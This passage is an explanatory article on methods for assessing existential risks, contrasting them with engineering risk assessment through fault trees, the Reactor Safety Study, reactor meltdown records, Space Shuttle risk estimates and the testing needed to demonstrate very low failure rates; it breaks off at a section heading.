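# Methods for assessing and reducing existential risks, compared with conventional risk assessment

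## What conventional risk assessment relies on, and what existential risks lack

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Nuclear engineers, aircraft makers, insurers and health agencies use it, and their standard methods draw on long records of accidents, breakdowns and test results. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In recent decades researchers, and lately governments, have tried to assess these risks too, including those from asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war, physics experiments and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so assessors lack the records that the standard methods depend on.

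### Hazards, risks and catastrophes

Risk analysts have never fully agreed on what "risk" means. *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a textbook chapter, retells a story from the risk researcher Stan Kaplan about a committee that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis set up to define the word. After four years, the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it. A later committee of the society (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) listed seven acceptable definitions in the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* and left the choice open.

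The distinction between risk and hazard is less contentious. A hazard is something that could cause harm. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small aboard a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. They loosely express risk as hazard divided by safeguards. On this view, better safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

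A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity on a worldwide scale, but definitions differ on how serious the harm must be. Under the U.S. Code, the term covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. A paper for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office set the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets that threshold.

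Definitions of "existential risk" also vary. In American law, the term covers only human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition shaped the academic field, adds any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which survivors could never rebuild civilisation, or a permanent global totalitarian regime.

### Three questions and a cycle

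According to Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst lists scenarios and gives each scenario *s* a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the set of all the triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*).

Many engineers reduce this to one number. The engineering textbook page *Definition of Risk*, from TU Delft, gives the common formula, probability multiplied by consequences, alongside the wider definition. Kaplan and Garrick thought the product misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. For example, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected toll as 8,000 certain deaths a year, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability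 of at least that much. Aven and colleagues likewise accept expected losses as informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise". An insurer with a million policies will see its losses settle near the average, but losses from extinction cannot average out because there is only one humanity.

A list of scenarios is also never complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants, worried less about the accidents it covered than about those its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts should add a category called "other" and estimate its probability as they would for any scenario, using the fact that nothing in it has yet occurred. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a type of plant with thousands of combined years of operation, but much less so for a technology that is a few years old, because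 a short period without accidents is compatible with almost any level of danger.

In practice, the three questions are part of a cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating and monitoring risks. Suppose a power station's turbine sometimes shuts down without warning, which engineers call a trip. The operators identify the trip as something that can go wrong, then analyse how often it happens and what follows. Next they evaluate whether the risk is tolerable. OPSS, the British regulator of product safety, defines evaluation as the step that combines the assessment with policy considerations such as public perception. The operators might treat the risk by installing a new part or a backup system. They then monitor the turbine and log each further trip, which gives them better figures for the next cycle.

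### Two kinds of probability, two kinds of uncertainty

"How likely" can refer to a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. A degree of belief measures someone's confidence, and it applies to events that happen once, such as a particular horse winning tomorrow's race. Kaplan and Garrick connect the two with a lottery basket that holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone about to draw a coupon blindfolded has a certain confidence of getting number 632 or lower. Giving the horse a probability of 0.632 means having that same confidence that it will win.

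Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a degree of belief when evidence arrives. For the turbine, let *f* be the unknown yearly frequency of trips and *E* the plant's record so far:

*p*(*f* given *E*) = *p*(*f*) × *p*(*E* given *f*) / *p*(*E*)

The term *p*(*f*), the prior, expresses what the engineers believed beforehand from the turbine's design and from similar plants. Suppose one engineer expects one trip a year and another expects ten, and each gives that prior only as much weight as a single year of observation. If the plant then records 50 trips in 25 years, the theorem brings their estimates to about 2.0 and 2.3 trips a year. Without those 25 years of data, their estimates would still differ by a factor of ten. Existential risk assessment is in roughly this position. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*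 that evidence is so sparse that the choice of prior matters far more than it does in most of science.

Analysts also distinguish chance from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack of knowledge. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates chance with a roll of fair dice, whose result no amount of study will predict. A Los Angeles case recalled by Kaplan and Garrick, in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox, illustrates epistemic uncertainty. The man would have said that reaching in was perfectly safe, but one look inside would have changed his mind. More research can help with missing knowledge, whereas dealing with chance requires changing the odds or reducing the stakes. However, the National Academies warn that research can also widen the range of uncertainty by exposing sources that nobody had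 recognised.

### The conditions that ordinary practice takes for granted

The turbine is easy to assess partly because it and others like it have tripped before, so engineers can estimate how often trips occur. It is also a bounded system, and engineers know its parts and can trace how a fault in one affects the rest. Aven and colleagues call a system complex when knowledge of its components does not yield an accurate prediction of the whole, and much of engineering consists of keeping machines from becoming complex in this sense.

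The operators can also test the turbine on a rig or in a trial run, and when it fails they can take it apart and correct the design. This assumes that somebody is left to correct it. Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, remarked that apocalyptic predictions are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". A plane crash, by contrast, is a disaster for those on board and their families, but the airline industry survives it and learns from it.

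Existential hazards lack these supports to very different degrees.

| Hazard | Comparable events | Bounded system | Testing | Learning from failures | Losses society can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Craters and sky surveys | Yes: orbits follow known laws | Deflection methods are experimental | From small impacts | Not from the largest |
| Pandemics | Natural ones; no engineered one | No: spread depends on travel, cities and behaviour | Vaccines and drugs, not whole outbreaks | From natural outbreaks | Not from the worst |
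| Nuclear war | Two bombings in 1945; no nuclear exchange | No: leaders' decisions drive it | Weapons, not wars | Mostly from near misses | No |
| Advanced AI | None at this scale | No: developers, users and rivals all matter | Existing models, not future ones | From smaller incidents | Not in the extreme cases |

Asteroids come closest to an ordinary engineering problem. Willis and colleagues report that an object about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, strikes roughly once every 100 years. One of 300 metres strikes roughly every 100,000 years, and one of 3,000 metres, large enough to cause worldwide devastation, roughly every 10 million years. For pandemics, they found strong evidence that natural outbreaks will increase but little evidence about laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens. Scientists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well, but estimates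 of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. On AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling in 2024, and they judged the likelihood of catastrophe deeply uncertain, partly because it depends on what people decide to do.

Even for asteroids, a good estimate of how often large objects strike is not enough to determine whether humanity would survive an impact. Willis and colleagues have low confidence in current understanding of how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction.

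In 2022, Congress nonetheless passed a law requiring a federal report on these risks within a year and every ten years after that, with expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues, who did the analysis at the research organisation RAND, chose not to make probabilities its main output. They argued that the evidence for several hazards was too thin, and that the hazards arise from such different processes that a common scale of probability times consequence is hard to justify. They doubted that expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts, would solve these problems for the newest or least understood hazards.

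Beard and colleagues disagree on both counts. They argue that governments and funders need quantified estimates to divide money among hazards, and sometimes to judge a technology that lowers one risk while raising another, and that structured elicitation is the most underused way of getting those estimates. Refusing to state a number does not remove the need to choose, but a number with very little support may be a worse guide than an admission of ignorance. The usefulness of existing estimates therefore depends heavily on how people produced them.

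### Where the published numbers come from

Beard and colleagues collected 67 claims about the likelihood of existential catastrophes, across 13 kinds of hazard, in a survey republished as a book chapter in 2024. They sorted the methods into ten groups and rated each on how rigorously it uses the limited evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how accessible it is to a small research team, and how useful it is for policy and communication.

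| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as from humanity's position in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation from past events and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams that work backwards from an accident to its possible causes) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables and their conditional probabilities) | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
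| Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give some respondents more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

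No method scored best on every criterion, and each scored low or very low on at least one. The ratings are informal judgements, so small differences between rows are not very meaningful.

Of the 66 sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on the subjective opinion of the author or of other people, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Expert judgement can be useful, and other sciences use it routinely, but Beard and colleagues object to how these sources used it. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their own uncertainty reliably, yet few of the assessors reported any such training or said how unsure they were.

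Using a formal model did not guarantee agreement either. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the danger of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Tonn and Stiefel (2013) were similarly critical in an earlier evaluation, *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*. They held that no existing estimate of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. They compared seven methods, some of which try to represent ignorance explicitly. In one, an assessor might say that human adaptability supports a 30% probability of surviving the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability of not surviving, and leave the remaining 60% uncommitted. Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods. Beard and colleagues resist one version of this, in which a panel sees all the results before giving its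 own estimate, because it could merge distinct perspectives and lose what each had to offer.

Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), raised a more basic problem in a reply to the survey. As GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* explains, a probability of existential catastrophe means little until its author states how severe an event must be to count. Baum splits the quantity in two:

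*P*(existential catastrophe) = *P*(event) × *P*(severity reaches the threshold, given the event)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war over some period is 10%. If the threshold is the collapse of civilisation and one such war in five would cause it, the risk is 2%. If the threshold is extinction and one war in a thousand would cause it, the risk is 0.01%, or 200 times smaller. Most of the studies in the survey estimated only the chance of the event. Beard and colleagues had acknowledged this gap, but Baum's equation shows how much it can affect the result. Filling it requires research on how survivors would cope, a subject quite remote from the causes of wars or eruptions.

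Baum also noticed from the ratings that the methods that give better results are harder to use. Analysts should therefore ask whether a number would change any decision before they put effort into getting a good one. An action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease but replied that researchers could easily improve on both. In their original survey, they had already noted that many assessors neglected to explain the reasoning behind an estimate or state how uncertain it is, though both take little effort.

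## Fault trees and event trees: how engineers estimate rare accidents

Beard and colleagues rated fault trees as only middling for estimating existential risk. But engineers have used them since the 1960s to estimate the probability of accidents that had never happened. Some have happened since, so we can compare the estimates with actual events.

Fault trees and event trees are part of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates the probability of an accident by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. PRA can be used for an accident that has never happened, as long as the events that lead to it are familiar. By 1975, no American commercial reactor of the standard water-cooled types had melted its core, but engineers had records of pumps that failed to start and valves that stuck.

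### How to build a PRA

The analyst first chooses an accident to put at the top of a fault tree, then works backwards, asking what could directly cause it and what could cause each of those causes. The analyst stops at "basic events" that need no further breakdown, such as a pump failing to start. Events are connected to their causes by gates. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below it happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if at least one does.

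*PFL: a Probabilistic Logic for Fault Trees* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example from an oil and gas pipeline. One form of corrosion requires water in the pipe AND an acid medium. The acid medium requires hydrogen sulphide OR oxygen OR carbon dioxide.

The next step is to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that are enough to cause the accident. The pipeline has three: water with hydrogen sulphide, water with oxygen, and water with carbon dioxide. Even before assigning probabilities, the analyst can see that keeping the pipe dry would prevent this corrosion, because all three sets include water. Removing the oxygen would eliminate only one set.

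Analysts then quantify the tree using failure rates for parts, taken from operating records, and estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. If the events below an AND gate are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities. For events below an OR gate, adding the probabilities is accurate enough when they are small.

An event tree works forwards from a first failure and splits at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks in a reactor. The core survives if the emergency cooling works and melts if it doesn't. If the core melts, the tree splits again according to whether the containment building holds. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and its frequency is the frequency of the first failure multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path. Engineers get these branch probabilities from fault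 trees.

### Two generators and a shared cause

Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all three sources at a rate of:

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004 times a year

That is about once in 25,000 years. The calculation assumes that one generator's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Real generators often share a fuel supply, a room, a manufacturer or a maintenance crew. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several safeguards at once. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly.

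Now suppose that 5% of each generator's failures come from a cause that stops both. The shared cause then strikes with probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and each generator fails on its own with probability 0.019. The new rate is:

0.1 × (0.001 + 0.019 × 0.019) ≈ 0.00014 times a year

This is about once in 7,300 years, more than three times as often as before. The shared cause accounts for one in twenty generator failures but nearly three-quarters of the blackouts.

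A shared cause also limits the benefit of adding equipment. If the generators failed independently, a third would make a total blackout 50 times rarer, but if the shared cause disables all three, it reduces the rate by only about a quarter, to 0.0001 a year. Buying a different kind of generator, or putting it in another building, might help far more than adding another copy.

An event tree extends the example to what happens after a blackout. Suppose batteries keep the cooling system running for a few hours, and in nine blackouts out of ten the crew restores some power in time. The core then overheats about 0.000014 times a year.

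Every input in this chain is uncertain. If the shared cause accounts for 1% of generator failures instead of 5%, the blackout rate is about 0.00006 a year, and if it accounts for 20%, the rate is about 0.0004. Analysts therefore give each input a range of values. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times, which produces a spread of answers. The spread reflects uncertainty about the numbers in the tree, but not about causes the analyst left out.

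Two accidents show how a shared cause can defeat separate safeguards. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. According to Bartel, the operators had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely. At Fukushima in 2011, emergency power was available after the earthquake, but the tsunami that followed disabled it.

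### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until 1975, had long wanted a credible estimate of the probability of a reactor disaster. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage, but it did not calculate how likely such an accident was. Bartel recounts that some experts refused to give a probability because any figure would encourage the belief that it could be known.

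Later attempts produced irreconcilable estimates. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two from the mid-1960s. One put the chance of a major accident at no more than one in 500 years of operation, and the other at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The manufacturer General Electric later claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance were below one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Reaching a probability as small as General Electric's almost certainly requires multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts as though no single cause could disable them all, but a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor.

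Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme, and by the end of the decade nuclear engineers were using them to compare designs. The push for a full study was political. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of nuclear power, asked to see an unpublished update of the 1957 report. The update had found even worse consequences because reactors had grown. The AEC refused but promised a new study, which Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would lead. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision.

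About 60 people worked on the study for three years, and it cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then replaced the AEC as regulator, published the final report in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team used event trees to define thousands of accident paths and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, "even where no data on total system failure exist". They modelled two plants in detail and applied the results to all American nuclear power plants.

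They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). With 100 reactors, that meant about one melt every 200 years. Most melts would do little harm outside the plant, because the containment would hold in or filter out much of the radioactivity. The team estimated the harm for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people within about a year at one in 100 million per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, this was about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American city.

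Such comparisons made the study famous but also drew criticism. The executive summary gave the uncertainty in the probabilities as a factor of five in either direction. Readers could easily take the meteorite figure to be as reliable as the airline statistics printed near it. After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Some errors, such as the inadequate treatment of common-cause failures, made reactors look too safe. Rasmussen's team had also made reactors look too dangerous by often using cautious values favoured by regulators and by giving operators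 no credit for improvising as they did at Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues saw no way to weigh these errors against each other, so they could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

They accepted that the trees can never be complete, and held that an analyst can at most show with reasonable assurance that whatever is missing is small. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, was more sceptical than the rest. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show, with high confidence, that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone had established. If he was right, a PRA cannot justify confidence well beyond the operating record, which is the main reason people want one.

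In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and conceded that the peer review had been inadequate. Two months later, a reactor core partially melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### What Three Mile Island confirmed and refuted

The accident began when pumps in the plant's secondary cooling loop failed. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from working. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, which misled the operators into turning off pumps that the reactor needed.

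Rasmussen's team had been right about the general type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. Before 1975, safety work had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than people had thought. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Rasmussen's team had also predicted that the containment could keep the consequences of a core melt small, as it did in this accident.

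They had not foreseen the particular sequence of events at Three Mile Island. Neither of the plants they modelled had the same design, and none of their sequences had operators switching off working pumps because they had misread a meter. Fault trees are best for tracing broken parts, while later methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are designed to find harmful commands to equipment that works.

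The accident also cast doubt on the headline estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years by 1975 and, with some 50 plants in operation, perhaps 400 by March 1979. If the estimate was right, the chance of having had a melt by then was only about 2%. Either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low for the reactors of the time, and one accident is not enough to show which.

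### How many meltdowns?

Four more decades of reactor operation have provided a better test, although the result depends on how meltdowns are counted. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. This is about one per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 10,000 to one per 1,000. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts Fukushima once and gets one per 5,000.

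| What to count | Number in 15,000 reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged cores | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 |
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 2.7 |
| Only accidents from a risk that analysts had already recognised | 1 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

The three Fukushima meltdowns can be counted as one event, because the same tsunami caused them all and they are not independent evidence, or as three, because a PRA estimates damage per reactor. Chernobyl can be left out because its Soviet design was quite unlike the American plants that Rasmussen's team studied. To be consistent, one should then also subtract the operating years of similar reactors, which would make the remaining rate somewhat higher.

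The last row follows the judgement of Benjamin and colleagues, who class Fukushima as a known risk that occurred and attribute Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to factors outside the analyses of the time. Leaving out accidents that the analyses didn't cover is a fair way to test the sequences in a model, but not its total, because people near a reactor are exposed to those accidents too.

Both counts leave out many events. In a companion paper, *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) exclude seven events at experimental and demonstration reactors, such as one at Chalk River in Canada in 1952, arguing that including them would be misleading. They also exclude commercial accidents that melted less than 1% of the core, including two at Saint-Laurent in France. These exclusions make sense for estimating the danger of a large modern plant, but anyone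 studying how often a new technology surprises its designers should probably include the early reactors.

If the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year had been correct for every reactor in the world, 15,000 reactor-years would have produced 0.75 accidents on average, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. The estimate was therefore probably too low for the world's reactors, though not absurdly so. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times the estimate, because Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years.

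Defenders of the study had argued that its error was smaller or nonexistent. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) included the record of US Navy reactors and concluded that the estimate was too low by at most a factor of four. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's estimate of the average risk was most likely 12 times too high, though it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. The limit of four has held up fairly well, since it matches the count of three accidents, but the claim that the study was 12 times too pessimistic is hard to reconcile with the world's record.

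Because meltdowns are rare, analysts also use precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage if something else had gone wrong. They use a PRA to estimate the probability that each precursor would have ended in core damage, then add these probabilities and divide the total by the number of reactor-years of operation. Ten precursors with a 1% chance each, in 1,000 reactor-years, would give an estimate of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years.

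On this basis the NRC estimated a rate of 0.0023 per reactor-year for 1969–1979, or about one in 430, about 46 times the Rasmussen team's figure. Wheatley and colleagues found that the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, as owners refitted their plants and learned from the accident. They conclude that current PRA estimates for American plants, below one in 10,000, are plausible.

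The early figure may be inflated, because it treats core damage at Three Mile Island as inevitable, although the valve might have closed. The method also depends on the models it is meant to check. The NRC's PRA models did not include 30% of the significant precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

### The Space Shuttle

According to *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, NASA used mathematical risk analysis in the Apollo programme, dropped it when the results were unacceptably pessimistic, and then designed the Shuttle without it.

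In January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly one in 100. At the managers' figure, a Shuttle could launch every day for 300 years with one expected loss. Feynman noted that of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the kind that destroyed Challenger, 121 had failed.

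| Source | Estimated chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | Roughly 1 in 100 |
| A contractor's engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| A second contractor's analysis, using more failure data, 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| NASA's first PRA, covering part of the Shuttle, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
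| An unpublished partial analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full PRAs, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Retrospective estimate for the first flight, 2011 | 1 in 12 |
| Actual record: two losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

Challenger was destroyed after the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier shuttle flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through. The bridge was not supposed to crack at all, so the crack is a sign that the engineers do not understand it and is not evidence of a safety margin. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice the predicted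 value.

The later estimates benefit from hindsight. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's most recent PRA to work out the risk at earlier points in the programme. Benjamin and colleagues report the result for the first flight as one in 12. Pearlman (2011), relaying a story in *Florida Today*, gave slightly different figures from an internal NASA study: one in 9 for each of the first nine flights and one in 10 for each of the next 16, up to and including Challenger.

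The loss of one Shuttle in the first 25 flights is consistent with the retrospective estimate of one in 10 per flight. At that risk, 25 flights would produce 2.5 losses on average, but there would still be about a 27% chance of one loss or none. The record is also consistent with a considerably lower risk. Hamlin's model includes what NASA learned from both accidents, and analysts who know how a system failed may give that failure too much weight.

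Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, despite growing experience, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell by about 40% after engineers redesigned the Shuttle following the loss of Challenger. It later rose by about 80% when NASA, complying with a regulator's directive, stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank and more debris began to strike the craft. Foam debris destroyed Columbia in 2003.

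Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time. If the true risk was about one in 10, the PRA would have given about one in 50. That is a serious underestimate, but it is still 2,000 times the managers' figure and might well have stopped the programme for repairs. The longer version of their paper adds that neither the Challenger nor the Columbia accident came from a wholly unknown danger. Engineers knew beforehand that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the craft, but they gave these failures probabilities that were much too low.

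Among other rockets, the size of the error seems to depend on how new the design is. Across 19 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1999, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% over the long run. The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed in great haste, began with about ten times the risk that known causes could explain. The American Delta began with almost no excess risk, because most of the faults had already shown up in its predecessor, Thor.

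### Why rankings are more reliable than totals

The two-generator example also shows why a PRA can be useful even when its total is wrong. Suppose the grid fails once a year instead of once a decade. The blackout rate is then ten times higher, but the shared cause still accounts for nearly three-quarters of it, so the engineers should still deal with that first. An error that scales every path equally does not change their order, but other errors can. For example, if the shared cause actually accounts for less than about 2% of generator failures, separate breakdowns are the larger problem.

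The reactor record fits this pattern. Rasmussen's team raised the priority of small leaks and lowered that of large ones, and the Three Mile Island accident supported their judgment. They also identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger, though the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis review, said about 40 years later that the study had missed no important accident sequences. Benjamin and colleagues judged it less favorably, and the disagreement is partly about how finely to divide sequences. The study included a small leak followed by a loss of cooling, but not operators turning off the pumps because a panel misled them.

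Lewis and colleagues advised against using PRA to produce absolute numbers unless analysts have adequate data and can quantify the uncertainty. Where data are limited, they recommended using the trees to map how accidents could unfold, and giving at most upper and lower bounds. The NRC and other regulators nonetheless now use total core-damage frequency as a test of safety. The usual international guideline for older plants is one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

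More detailed models have not removed the difficulty. The PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 4,260 fault trees, 21,730 basic events, 350 groups of parts that could fail from a common cause, and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. Wheatley and colleagues report that only highly specialised experts can attempt to understand such models fully. Estimates for different plants can vary by a factor of 100, partly because some plants are safer and partly because the analysts used different methods.

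Leaving out a possible route to an accident lowers the estimate, so a sum over known scenarios will be too low unless the analysts have overestimated other parts of the risk. For a reactor, long experience with similar plants limits how much is likely to be missing. Researchers have also drawn fault trees for nuclear war and for catastrophes caused by AI, but there is much less experience with these, and many of the basic events are human decisions for which nobody has a failure rate.

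## How much testing a very low failure probability requires

Engineers can try to measure a system's unknown failure rate by running it many times and counting the failures. If failures are rare, the count will usually be zero. A count of zero puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is higher than one might expect.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians then look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

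(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 1 in 100. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. A million trials are not enough, because a system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in a million would pass them all 37% of the time. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

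Some machines have targets far stricter than one in a million. Critical electronics in civil aircraft must fail less than once per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure of a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

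Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing a target of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions would require. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target would require running all 10,000 copies for about 340 years without a failure.

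Systems that seldom have to act are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test each response in a tenth of a second, the test would take about 16 months by Butler and Finelli's formula. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so engineers cannot shorten its tests this way.

### Why fixing bugs does not close the gap

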